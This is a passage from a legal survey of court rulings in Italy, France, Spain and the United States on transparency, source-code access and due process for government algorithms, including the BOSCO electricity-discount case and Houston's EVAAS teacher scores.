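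In *Italy* (2026), a survey of the country's law on automated decisions, Galetta and D'Ancona interpret the December judgment as also requiring disclosure of source code. That is a plausible reading of "full knowability", but neither of the Council of State's 2019 judgments mentions source code. Only the 2017 Lazio ruling expressly orders its release. The difference matters to suppliers because a public body can often explain a rule, its priorities and its data without handing over the program.

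Under the second principle, a decision may not rest on the algorithm alone. A human must be able to check the result and either confirm or overrule it. This requirement is in tension with the April judgment, in which the same section of the Council of State praised the absence of human intervention in routine sorting. The European rule behind the principle also has exceptions, including one for fully automated decisions authorised by a national law that contains suitable safeguards. The court did not discuss this exception in its December judgment.

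The judgment requires someone who can verify the outcome. Having an official redo 210,000 transfers by hand would make little sense, but a ministry could explain contested placements and correct the wrong ones. The Bari case suggests that this can work. In August 2017 the Council of State issued an interim order requiring the ministry to re-examine the teachers' placements "beyond" the computer's automatic results, and by the 2018/19 school year the teachers were working in upper secondary schools. But the correction took about three years and required a court order, and a nominal human check would not reduce automation bias.

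Finally, the algorithm must not discriminate. The court took this condition from the preamble to the EU's data protection regulation, which calls for measures to correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects based on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. Even an algorithm that is knowable and subject to human checks can discriminate. If the input data would produce a discriminatory result, someone has to correct the data.

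The teachers' case involved unequal treatment that came from the transfer rules themselves, rather than discrimination of that kind. Special-needs teachers had to stay in that type of post for five years, and the ministry made no exception for them in the 2016 round, although the 2015 law had waived a separate three-year restriction for other teachers. The Council of State found this unreasonable, and software that worked perfectly would still have applied the unlawful restriction.

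The three conditions do not include an independent audit before launch. The April judgment requires public bodies to test their own software, and under both judgments the courts examine it afterwards. Outside experts examine the software only if someone sues, obtains the code and pays for the analysis, as Gilda did.

### France's limit on self-revising algorithms

The program before the Italian judges applied fixed rules, but the December judgment also allows software in decisions that involve discretion. France's Constitutional Council had already considered the limits of such permission in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, when it reviewed a data protection law that let public bodies base decisions about individuals entirely on an algorithm.

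The Council upheld the law because of its safeguards. The public body must state in the decision that an algorithm produced it, and the person can ask for the main features of how the algorithm works. The person can also demand an administrative review, in which the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone. Fully automated decisions may not use sensitive data, such as health or religion. Public bodies must also understand the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it handled the person's case.

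An algorithm therefore may not be the sole basis for a decision if it can change its own rules without the responsible body's control and approval. Developers could still use machine learning by training a statistical model, freezing it and submitting each new version for approval. But officials would have to explain its results in detail, which may be much harder than approving the model.

France thus accepts a first decision without human involvement, as long as a person can review it later, while the Italian principle requires human control within the process. The two courts also treat secrecy differently. The French law protects certain secrets, such as those of national defence and public security. If a public body cannot describe how an algorithm works without revealing one of these secrets, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis for a decision.

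### Does selling to the state mean accepting disclosure?

The Council of State answered suppliers in one sentence of the December judgment. It said their confidentiality should be given no weight, because companies that put their software at the service of public power evidently accept the consequences "in terms of necessary transparency".

This makes some sense, because a company chooses to bid for a public contract, whereas a teacher cannot choose another ministry. The company also knows that public bodies have to give reasons for their decisions, and can include the cost of disclosure in its price. HPE's program was made to order for a task that only the ministry performs, so it was presumably worth less to competitors than a product with many potential customers.

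The sentence is, however, a weak account of what suppliers agreed to. The judgment cites no contract. A ministry may have promised to keep the code confidential, in which case the supplier agreed to secrecy. Companies that signed contracts before 2019 could not have known of the ruling. A supplier may also have built its product from components that belong to other firms, which never dealt with the state. And a company that expected some openness may have expected an explanation to teachers or an inspection by a court expert, rather than publication.

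The law offers a firmer basis for disclosure than implied consent. The EU's trade secrets directive leaves in place national rules that require disclosure in the public interest, so a legislature can impose the duty whether or not suppliers agree. A court can also protect the teachers without making anyone disclose a secret. In the December case the Council of State annulled the transfer procedure because the ministry could not explain it, but did not order the release of any code. On that approach a supplier may keep its secret, but the public body cannot rely on a decision that the secret prevents it from explaining. The body that chose the software bears the loss, and it can protect itself by demanding better terms in the next contract.

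The supplier HPE took no part in the case that led to the 2017 Lazio judgment, and only lawyers for the teachers and the state spoke at the hearing for the December 2019 judgment. Neither court therefore had to examine evidence that a particular piece of code was a valuable secret.

Other countries give a supplier's claim to confidentiality more weight. *Case 3 Irrational Recruitment System* (2026) collects national experts' answers to an invented case in which a job applicant asks for a recruitment algorithm's source code. In Austria, according to the Austrian expert, an authority's file would include the code only exceptionally. Even then the applicant might not see it, because the European Convention on Human Rights and the country's data protection act protect trade secrets as a fundamental right. The EU's Court of Justice also favoured weighing the interests case by case in its 2025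 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a supplier's confidentiality never counts.

### From case law to statute

The Public Contracts Code of 2023 turned the judges' conditions into legislation, though only for public procurement. Under Article 30, contracting authorities must automate their work where possible, including with artificial intelligence. Bidders have the right to know when an automated process affects them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. A person must be involved in the process and able to check, confirm or refute the result, and the authority must take measures against discrimination. Each authority must also publish a list of the automated tools it uses.

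Article 30 requires authorities that buy or develop such tools to secure the source code, the documentation and anything else needed to understand how the tools work. Tender documents must also provide for the maintenance needed to correct errors. These rules deal with the supplier problem better than presumed consent does, because companies know the terms before they bid. The documentation would also help with the gaps that Gilda's engineers found, since it may matter as much as the code.

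An authority that holds the source code may not have to show it to others. Galetta and D'Ancona conclude that Article 30 gives affected bidders a right of access to source code. But Article 35 of the same law excludes access to digital platforms covered by intellectual property rights, unless a competing bidder needs it to defend its interests in court. The two provisions are compatible if the authority always obtains the source code and a bidder sees it only when a dispute requires it.

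A company that loses a tender has clearer statutory rights than a teacher whom the ministry transfers. Some Italian scholars argue that Article 30's principles should extend to everyone affected by automated administration. For now, teachers can rely on the 2019 case law.

Law 132/2025, Italy's general law on artificial intelligence, applies more widely. Article 14 lets public bodies use AI to work faster and improve services, provided that people can find out how it works and that its use is traceable. AI may only support the person who makes the decision, and that person remains solely responsible for it. Article 3 adds general principles, including transparency, explainability and human oversight. However, Article 14 has no equivalent of the duty to secure source code.

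The law may not cover the kind of software that started the litigation. It uses the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which requires software to infer from its input how to produce an output. According to the Act's preamble, the definition should not include systems that only carry out rules defined by people, so a program of fixed if-then rules would probably fall outside it.

### The conditions in practice

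Public bodies have been slow to act on the first condition. In 2023 Galetta and Pinotti estimated that in most cases Italian administrations did not tell people that they used automation. People who do not know that a decision was automated can make little use of their right to an explanation. Each body also tends to have its own software, often proprietary and developed by outside firms.

In *The Machinery of Government*, Huyskes concludes that the teachers' case set no significant precedent for public debate or transparency about algorithms in Italian government. She asked 35 people for interviews, including officials she knew worked with such systems, and only 14 agreed. Refusing an interview is legal, and some officials may have been wary because Huyskes had campaigned for more openness. Still, she found that much of the secrecy came from institutional habits rather than from the technology,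 and requiring agencies to disclose source code would not change those habits by itself.

The procurement rules are also hard to judge by their results so far. Fully automated tenders had not yet been introduced when the journalist Pierluigi Bizzini wrote about the new code, according to *Pierluigi Bizzini*, AlgorithmWatch's page summarising his articles. By 2026, according to Galetta and D'Ancona, the national workplace insurance agency was using AI to automate tenders and contract management.

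The ministry dropped the 2016 algorithm but later used another to assign teachers on short-term contracts, which also caused serious disruption. In AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithm that blew up Italy's school system*, a union official in Sicily blames the whole hiring process as well as the algorithm. Teachers often entered wrong data because the online form was confusing, so their scores could be wrong before the software assigned any posts.

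## Spain's BOSCO: the public's right to source code

In 2018, Civio, a non-profit foundation that monitors Spanish public bodies, requested the source code of BOSCO, a government program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. In 2025, the Supreme Court ordered the government to provide it. Civio had no personal stake in the program, unlike the Italian teachers' union, which got the education ministry's code because the transfers had directly affected its members. The state had created and owned BOSCO, which made the case easier than one about a company's code.

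### The discount and the program

Spain's *bono social* ("social voucher") lowers the electricity bills of people the law classes as vulnerable consumers. The Supreme Court's judgment in the case, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), describes two main ways to qualify. Some people qualify because their income is below a limit, which depends on household size and can rise for reasons such as disability, single parenthood or gender violence. Others qualify regardless of income, including large families and pensioners who receive the minimum retirement or permanent disability pension. According to the judgment, the discount is 35 per cent of the energy charge, or 50 per cent for "severely vulnerable" consumers, who must meet lower income limits.

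People apply to an electricity company rather than to the ministry. The company has five working days to enter their details in BOSCO, which has run on the ministry's website since late 2017. Within another five working days, BOSCO checks the details against official records and reports that the applicant meets the conditions, does not meet them, or could not be checked. The company must follow the result.

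This arrangement protects privacy, because the company does not see some of the personal data behind the answer. But BOSCO gives a reason only when it cannot complete the check. Applicants who are refused get no reason and have no other way to find out why.

The government's lawyers described BOSCO as an auxiliary tool. Spain's data protection agency disagreed in November 2024 and classed its results as automated individual decisions under European data protection law. The Supreme Court also found that BOSCO determines the outcome once the company has entered the data.

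### Errors found without the code

In 2019, according to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the foundation revealed significant errors in BOSCO that kept eligible people from getting the discount. It described two of them in court: BOSCO refused the discount to widows and asked large families for consent that the law did not require.

The judgment does not explain what caused either error, but the eligibility rules suggest how they could arise. A widow's pension does not automatically qualify a person, so a widow may have to qualify on her income. A program that checked only the type of pension would refuse her even if she earned very little. The fault would be the missing income check, even if every line in the program was correct.

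The rules on large families are clearer. Under the ministerial order that governs BOSCO, the income check applies to them only if they seek the larger discount. Their income is irrelevant to the ordinary discount, so the company does not need to look it up or ask for their consent to do so.

Civio made these criticisms without the source code, but it had two documents that the ministry had to release. The functional analysis specified what the program does and how, and the test cases listed applicants' possible situations and the result BOSCO should give in each. A reader who knows the law can use such documents to find where the ministry has misunderstood it. For example, if a test case specifies the wrong result for a widow, the rule is wrong even if the programmers coded it correctly.

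But both documents describe the program the ministry meant to have. An auditor would need the code to check whether the programmers had built that program (Colorado's had not) and whether it made errors in situations the test cases left out. For the same reason, it matters which version the auditor reads, and Civio had asked for the one then in use.

The court that first heard the case ruled in 2021 that the documents were enough to show how BOSCO worked and whether it worked correctly, and it dismissed the alleged errors as unfounded. The court added that applicants could send in documents if BOSCO could not calculate a result, but this does not help someone whom BOSCO has refused outright.

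The Supreme Court reported the errors as Civio's claims and did not decide whether they existed. The legal scholar Susana de la Sierra states as fact that BOSCO had behaved irregularly and refused some potentially eligible people, in her August 2026 commentary for El Derecho, *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*.

### Seven years of refusals

On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the ecological transition ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code, and anything else that would show how the program worked. The ministry did not answer, which counted as a refusal, so Civio complained to the Transparency Council, the public body that reviews such refusals. The ministry told the council that a program was not a "document", that disclosure would endanger security and personal data, and that outsiders could copy the software without a licence.

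In February 2019, the Council rejected the security argument, which the ministry had barely explained, and ordered the release of everything Civio had requested except the code. It held that the code was the state's intellectual property.

Civio sued to obtain the code, and the government cited further grounds for secrecy, including economic policy and the confidentiality of official decision-making. A central administrative court in Madrid ruled against Civio in December 2021, and the National High Court upheld that decision in April 2024.

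Both courts reasoned that the law, not the program, determines whether a refusal is correct. A widow who can prove her income is below the limit does not need to show that BOSCO malfunctioned. She can appeal, and a judge can compare her circumstances with the statute. If that remedy worked well, the public would have much less need for the code.

Appealing a refusal works less well than the courts assumed. In the 2021 judgment, the court said that unsuccessful applicants could challenge an administrative decision, first within the administration and then in court. De la Sierra explains that the final step is a private act, the electricity company's decision whether to apply the discount, so applicants have to complain under consumer law. They must do so without knowing why BOSCO rejected them, and many will presumably conclude that they do not qualify.

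By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the Transparency Council had changed its position on access to public algorithms in decisions from January and September 2024. It withdrew from the case. At the hearing on 8 July 2025, Civio conceded that copyright protected the program and narrowed its fallback request to the part of the code that makes the decision. The court ruled for Civio in judgment 1119/2025, dated 11 September.

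### How the court weighed the interests

Spain's 2013 transparency act lets anyone ask for public information without giving a reason. The act lists twelve interests that may limit access, including public security, intellectual property and commercial interests. To withhold information on one of these grounds, a public body must justify the refusal, keep it proportionate to the harm, and consider whether a greater interest favours access. The court reads the limits narrowly because the right of access comes from the constitution, although the constitution does not class it as a fundamental right.

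The judges first considered the public interest in the code. BOSCO translates legal conditions into a programming language, and Civio wanted to check the translation. The program's result determines whether people at risk of energy poverty get help. Spanish law also requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, including automated ones, and the court found that the reasons for BOSCO's decisions were in the parameters of its code.

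The court also pointed out that an error in an automated system has a multiplier effect. An official who misreads a file gets one case wrong, but a program that mishandles a category containing one in every 200 applicants gets 5,000 cases wrong in a million. Each of those people sees only their own refusal, so the pattern may be visible only to somebody who reads the code or collects many complaints.

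The judges added that no independent authority supervised such programs, so outside scrutiny, apart from lawsuits, depended on access to the algorithm or the code. This part of their reasoning could weaken if Spain gave a regulator the power and staff to examine public software, because a ministry could then argue that the regulator was already checking the code in confidence.

On the other side of the scale was intellectual property. Civio had originally argued that the code worked as a legal rule, and that nobody can hold copyright in the law. The court rejected this and treated BOSCO as a tool for applying rules found elsewhere. (Italy's Council of State had taken the opposite view in 2019, when it treated the rule inside an algorithm as an administrative rule.)

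But the court gave the state's copyright little weight. Copyright exists to reward authors and let them recover what they have invested. Those aims matter much less when the state creates a program because the law requires it to, for a public purpose and largely outside any market. The mere risk that someone might exploit the code without permission could not justify secrecy. That risk also seems small, since the program only checks eligibility for one Spanish discount.

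The court said the ministry could reduce even that risk by forbidding Civio to distribute the code or use it for other purposes, warning it of its liability, having it sign an undertaking, or imposing a duty of confidentiality.

### The security objection

Security was the more serious obstacle. An attacker who has a program's code can study it in private for months, while one without it has to probe the live system, which can leave traces. The lower courts relied mainly on a report by the industry ministry's head of information technology, whose unit managed BOSCO. He warned of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the people responsible for the software do not yet know about. They therefore have no patch, their antivirus tools do not recognise the attack, and they may not notice it for a long time.

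BOSCO's database holds applicants' incomes and family circumstances, and records whether they have a disability or are victims of terrorism or gender violence. According to the report, an intruder could read or alter this information and try to reach the ministry's other databases. The National High Court also feared that tax and social security records were at risk. If a violent man found his former partner this way, a later court judgment could not undo the harm.

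In a second report, the government's National Cryptologic Centre made the general point that disclosing source code increases the severity of any application's vulnerabilities, and that the danger is greater when the software handles sensitive data. A ministry may also have written its code assuming that no outsider would read it. Even if secrecy is a poor substitute for good security, removing it could make a badly protected system less secure.

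In its account of the ruling, Civio calls the two reports "bizarre" and singles out the suggestion that intruders might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. This criticism is unfair, because criminals do hijack servers for this purpose, and the rest of the official's warning describes an ordinary kind of attack.

The Supreme Court took the reports more seriously. Its review was limited to questions of law, so it could not reopen the factual finding that disclosure carried a risk, but it could ask whether that risk justified a refusal. The transparency act requires weighing the risk against the public interest, which the lower courts had never done.

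The Cryptologic Centre's warning applied to every program, so if it justified keeping BOSCO secret, it would justify keeping all government software secret, and the right of access to code would have no effect. Parliament had made public security a limit to weigh in each case, not an absolute bar.

The judges also distinguished the program from the data it processes. The source code contains no personal details about applicants, so releasing it would not in itself reveal any. The court recognized the security risk that an intruder might use the code to reach those details, but held that designers can generally foresee such risks and strengthen a system against them.

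The court also considered that disclosure can improve security. A ministry that expects outsiders to read its code has a reason to write it more carefully, and independent readers may find flaws in time for the ministry to fix them. Spain had already published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app. In 2020 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, had recommended open code for such apps.

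Finally, the court found that the government had not described the risks to BOSCO in enough detail. Any danger was also confined to a narrow operation, which the government itself called auxiliary.

These arguments are enough to reject a blanket refusal, but they do not show that BOSCO's code was safe to release. The weakest is the claim that the danger was confined to one operation, because the lower courts had been worried about the databases connected to BOSCO. Radar COVID is also an imperfect comparison, since it did not check anyone's tax records. Outside readers improve security only if they report what they find and the ministry acts on it.

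Confidential access is perhaps a better answer to the security experts. If a few named people examine the code under a written undertaking, an attacker gains much less than if the code were published. The court suggested such terms when it discussed copyright, but they would work at least as well for security. However, fewer people would look for flaws.

Civio's fallback request for partial access offered another compromise. The lines that compare an applicant's income with the legal limit could be released without revealing how BOSCO connects to the tax agency. The government's lawyers replied that their objections covered the whole program and that Civio had not identified any part that was safe to release. Civio thought the government had to show why it could not separate the code. The court granted access to all of the code, so it did not have to settle the point. Partial access could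 have hidden errors in how the program retrieves data, and even a correct income test gives the wrong answer if it receives the wrong figure.

### What a watchdog gains

The judgment orders the government to give Civio the code but does not require it to publish the code. The operative part imposes no confidentiality terms, but in its reasoning the court invites the ministry to ask for some. Under such terms, Civio would be in much the same position as a third-party auditor. It could check the program against the law and report any errors, but other people could not repeat the check without requesting the code themselves.

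Civio's role helped its case. The court referred to a 2016 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary*, on when freedom of expression includes a right to obtain official information. The information must be of public interest and already available, and the requester must act as a watchdog and want it for public debate or scrutiny. Journalists, campaign groups, academic researchers and bloggers can all qualify as watchdogs.

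Spanish law gives the right of access to everyone, even people with purely private motives, which makes it broader than the right the Italian union used in 2017. Motives can still count when a court weighs access against another interest. A programmer who was curious about BOSCO would have the same right to ask as Civio, but perhaps a weaker claim if a court weighed access against security.

Watchdogs can sometimes explain an algorithm without seeing its code. Civio analysed 250 court decisions to explain a risk table that Spanish prisons use when deciding on temporary leave, then built a simulator of the table, according to its report on its work in 2025. BOSCO produces no comparable records, because its refusals contain no reasons.

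However, a private foundation is an uncertain replacement for a regulator. Civio chooses its own subjects, depends partly on donations and had to pay for years of litigation to examine one program. It also campaigns for disclosure, so its account of an error needs checking like anyone else's. Civio and other groups have proposed a compulsory national register of public algorithms, which would at least let people see which systems exist.

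### Code that belongs to a company

The court did not decide whether a public body must hand over code that a private company owns. It gave intellectual property little weight because the state had created BOSCO to carry out its own duties. A software company would have a commercial interest to protect, and could also rely on the transparency act's separate protection for economic and commercial interests, which the government did not invoke for BOSCO.

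The court declared that transparency "may require, on occasion" access to source code, so Civio's claim that the judgment now applies to any program that public bodies use and that affects citizens is too broad. The court's method would also apply to a company's program, because a court would still have to read the limits on access narrowly and weigh the actual harm of disclosure. The public interest would be as strong, since a wrong refusal hurts a widow just as much if a contractor wrote the code. But the case against disclosure would be stronger, as it was when teachers in Houston challenged scores produced by a vendor's secret formula.

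The case also concerned fixed rules, so the court did not have to decide whether the right of access extends to a statistical model's weights.

### After the judgment

According to Civio, the government had still not delivered the code by the end of 2025, more than seven years after the request. By then, no outsider had been able to check whether the program contained the alleged errors or others like them. Civio made enforcing the ruling one of its goals for 2026.

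Slow compliance is a wider problem in Spain. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that central government bodies had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level. A public body that loses a case can keep its code secret for some time by doing nothing. Because the program may change in the meantime, code delivered years later may not explain why BOSCO refused someone in 2018.

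The judgment has had more effect on legal debate. De la Sierra calls it a compass for the control of automated administration and notes that the case has already produced a large literature. A report on access to source code by Madrid's city council, which has to answer information requests itself, called the ruling especially relevant (Ayuntamiento de Madrid (2025)). The Transparency Council had already decided in favour of access to algorithms in 2024, so public bodies that refused such requests could already expect it to rule against them.

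## Houston's teacher scores: a vendor's secret and due process

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district used a statistical model owned by the software company SAS to rate many of its teachers, and it tried to remove those with the lowest scores. SAS did not show its source code to the teachers or the district. The federal judge in Houston, unlike the Spanish judges in the BOSCO case, had to consider a company's secret. In May 2017, he accepted the teachers' main argument without making SAS reveal anything.

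### How the model scored a teacher

The Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS) is a value-added model, which estimates how much a teacher contributed to pupils' test results by comparing those results with the ones expected from the pupils' earlier tests. A ranking by raw results would favour teachers whose pupils were already doing well.

Houston used one version of EVAAS for grades 3 to 8 and a simpler one for end-of-course exams, according to Houston Independent School District's *Understanding Value-Added Analysis* (2012), a set of answers for teachers. SAS gives the equations for both in a white paper. The simpler version predicts each pupil's result like this:

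predicted result = average result + b₁ × (first earlier score − its average) + b₂ × (second earlier score − its average) + …

The software calculates the averages and the weights (b₁, b₂ and so on) from the results of everyone who took the test. An earlier science score usually predicts a science result better than an earlier reading score does, so it gets more weight. SAS requires at least three earlier scores for each pupil.

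This invented example combines each pupil's earlier tests into one score. The average is 60 on both the earlier tests and the new one, and the weight is 0.8.

| Pupil | Earlier score | Predicted result | Actual result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | 50 | 52 | 49 | −3 |
| Ben | 55 | 56 | 57 | +1 |
| Chloe | 60 | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| Dan | 70 | 68 | 62 | −6 |
| Ella | 80 | 76 | 72 | −4 |

The differences add up to −20, so the five pupils scored on average 4 points less than predicted.

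Only part of this shortfall counts toward the teacher's score, because in a group of five, one child who slept badly before the exam can move the average a good deal. The model therefore pulls each teacher's score toward the average, more strongly when there is less evidence. This technique is called shrinkage. In its simplest form, it multiplies the average difference by n / (n + k), where n is the number of pupils and k is larger when pupils' results vary a lot compared with the differences between teachers. If k is 20, the teacher of these five pupils gets 5/25 of −4, or −0.8. A teacher with 20 pupils and the same average shortfall gets −2.

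Shrinkage protects teachers with few pupils from extreme scores caused by chance, but it also underrates outstanding teachers of small classes. Houston required at least seven pupils for a score, so the teacher in the example would not have received one.

The version for grades 3 to 8 analyses several subjects and years together. It assumes that what a child learned from earlier teachers carries over into later results, and it divides the credit when teachers share a class.

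The teacher in the example may know her own pupils' marks, but to check her score she would also need the 60, the 0.8 and the 20, which depend on thousands of other pupils' results. If the correct average for the new test were 58 rather than 60, every prediction would fall by 2 points, and her class's average shortfall would shrink from 4 points to 2.

### A score that could cost a job

According to Judge Stephen Smith's 2017 ruling in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30 per cent in 2014–15. The district measured it with EVAAS where it could. It divided each EVAAS score by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and sorted the resulting index into five ratings. An index between −1 and 1 meant no detectable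 difference from expected growth, and one below −2 was rated "well below". The teachers' expert pointed out that −2.01 and −1.99 received different ratings although there was no meaningful difference between them.

In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it identified as "ineffective" by their scores, and it evaluated principals on whether the district met that goal. Between 20 and 25 per cent of these teachers left in each of three school years. The union's president identified 12 members who had lost their contracts over low scores. All of them had resigned, retired or moved to other posts without formal termination proceedings.

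The union and nine teachers sued under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. A teacher's job counts as property while the contract lasts. The teachers wanted the court to stop the district from using the scores in dismissals and sought no damages, so they only had to show that the policy realistically threatened their jobs. The district asked Smith to decide the case in its favour without a trial.

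### The claims that failed

Smith rejected three of the four claims, including the argument that the scores were so biased and unstable that the district had no rational basis for using them. American courts ask only whether a policy has an arguably rational connection to a legitimate goal. One of the teachers' own experts accepted that there was "pretty good evidence" of a correlation between a teacher's score and her effect on test results. Smith found this sufficient because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

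A Tennessee court had been even more generous in 2016, in a dispute over bonuses based on another SAS model. It reasoned that a 68 per cent confidence level must be acceptable, since a civil claim needs only 51 per cent to succeed. The comparison is mistaken because a confidence level describes how often a method's margin of error would contain the true value, not how likely a particular teacher is to have deserved her rating.

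The teachers also called the system unconstitutionally vague. Smith disagreed, because the district had warned them that they could lose their jobs over a low score and had explained in general terms how EVAAS worked. The teachers also claimed that the district violated equal protection by making supervisors match their ratings of classroom teaching to the scores. The district denied having such a policy, and Smith did not think one would violate equal protection. But if supervisors did adjust their ratings, the appraisal lost an independent check on EVAAS.

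American constitutional law thus requires little of the rule itself. A school district may use a poor measure of teaching as long as the measure is not irrational.

### Why teachers could not check their scores

The surviving claim was about procedure: a district must give a teacher facing dismissal the reason in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it. For this claim, Smith asked only whether teachers could check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly by its own method, with the right data and working software, not whether that method measured good teaching.

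SAS treated its software as a trade secret, and the district neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to do so. The district admitted that mistakes could occur and that teachers would be unable to reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert had also tried and failed, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

The district would not promptly correct a score that it knew to be wrong. It told teachers that changing one teacher's score would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. Smith concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

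His main precedent was a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples were destroyed before the men could have them retested. The appeals court overturned the dismissals, even though the controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and had been able to question its director. Houston's teachers were in much the same position because they could not test their scores. The district had given them a general description of EVAAS and a list of the pupils linked to them, and its 2012 answers referred them to SAS's own publications.

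The district replied that a hearing officer could treat the score as one factor among several and give it little weight. Smith found this impossible to believe, because the district used the same score to define an ineffective teacher.

He also noted that most states monitor the quality of drug testing, but nobody monitored the quality of value-added ratings. An independent audit would presumably have lowered the risk of error, which courts consider when deciding what procedure is fair. But an audit might not have been enough, because the appeals court had given the controllers the right to a test of their own.

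### The settlement

The district argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith accepted this, but held that protecting those secrets did not justify violating the employees' rights. If a public body makes such important decisions with a secret algorithm incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". In 2019, Italy's Council of State similarly annulled teacher transfers without ordering the release of any code.

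Smith allowed the procedural claim to go to trial without overturning the policy, but the two sides settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers' statement *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge. It also agreed to set up a panel with teacher representatives to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported that the district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced the company.

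The agreement allows the district to use a vendor whose scores teachers can test, though the union's president said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet that standard. The agreement protected teachers from future dismissals but did not establish whether the scores of those who had already left were correct.

Outside researchers can use the scores alone to assess the model as a whole, but not to check whether SAS used the wrong pupils' marks for a particular teacher. *Methodological Concerns About the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS)*, a study of more than 1,700 Houston teachers' results, found the model about as valid and reliable as others of its kind, but possibly more biased.

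Texas still uses EVAAS to check the data that school districts submit when they nominate teachers for extra pay under the state's Teacher Incentive Allotment programme (TIA, 2025). SAS (2024) has published this version's equations, the rules for excluding test records and the cut-offs for each category. The model takes account of pupils' neighbourhoods and whether a school is rural, although SAS had argued in its white paper that adjustments for background were statistically unnecessary. The company can evidently publish enough for people to debate such choices while keeping its code secret, but a teacher would still need other pupils' data to reproduce her result.

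### A secret score at sentencing

Ten months before the Houston ruling, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a secret risk score at sentencing. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's risk assessment software. COMPAS compares an offender with a similar group and rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10.

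Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when he ruled out probation. He imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Northpointe treated the weights in COMPAS as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not check a score without knowing how the company had calculated it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that he had seen the same report as the judge, could correct any of the 21 listed answers about his past, such as the number of his arrests, and could argue that other evidence contradicted the score. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

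The court did restrict the use of COMPAS. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely live in the community under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

- the company has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors;
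- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody has yet validated the software for Wisconsin's population;
- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The Houston and Wisconsin rulings can be reconciled because the cases differed in two ways. Houston made the score a ground for removing teachers, while the Wisconsin court accepted that COMPAS made little or no difference to the sentence. Loomis could also check the facts about himself, but a teacher's score depended on records she could not see.

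However, correct facts do not guarantee a correct score. The disabled adults in Idaho whose care budgets fell because of reversed signs could have confirmed every entry on their forms without finding the error. Because COMPAS was secret, Loomis and the state also argued about how the software used gender. The court never established who was right, but still held that using gender made the scores more accurate.

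Judges learn from the warnings that a score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, so they will find it hard to know how far to discount it. Enforcing the rule that a score may be only one factor depends on judges' own accounts of what influenced them. Smith, by contrast, could compare the Houston district's similar assurance with its written policies.

### Reasons instead of code

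Coglianese and Lehr (2019) defend a more permissive view of the law in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*. They distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, which lets people look inside government, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires officials to justify what they do. They argue that American law requires nothing close to total disclosure under either kind of transparency, and that agencies can meet their duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning.

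This has some appeal, because courts don't ask officials for a record of every thought behind a decision either. Coglianese and Lehr also point out that most machine learning then used in government only advised people, for example by directing inspectors to restaurants likely to have broken food safety rules. An official still decided whether to impose a penalty and could give reasons.

The Houston case partly supports the view that a general explanation is enough. The district had told teachers what EVAAS was for and roughly how it worked. That was enough to defeat the vagueness claim, and Judge Smith did not order the release of any code, but it was not enough for dismissals. A general explanation may justify adopting the model, but it does not help a teacher whose score is wrong because someone entered the wrong data.

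Coglianese and Lehr could fairly reply that they defend only the responsible use of algorithms, and that a responsible district would have checked the scores. They were also writing about machine learning, which even its builders find hard to explain. EVAAS is a more traditional model whose equations people specified in advance, so SAS could probably have explained every step. Commercial secrecy kept the teachers from checking their scores, and better techniques for explaining algorithms would not have changed that.

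An independent expert could perhaps have recalculated contested scores confidentially, much as defense experts have inspected DNA software under protective orders. Partial access had not been enough in Houston, which suggests that the expert would have needed the complete code and data.

### The open-records route

A due process claim needs someone who stands to lose a job, a benefit or their liberty and can afford to sue. In *Access to Algorithms*, Bloch-Wehba (2020) argues that scholars have neglected the alternative offered by the Freedom of Information Act, its state equivalents and the First Amendment right of access to government proceedings. Anyone can use these laws, so the press or a campaign group can take on a burden that otherwise falls on people who are often poor. The laws also cast doubt on government contracts that promise vendors secrecy, and can require agencies to publish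 their rules before anyone asks.

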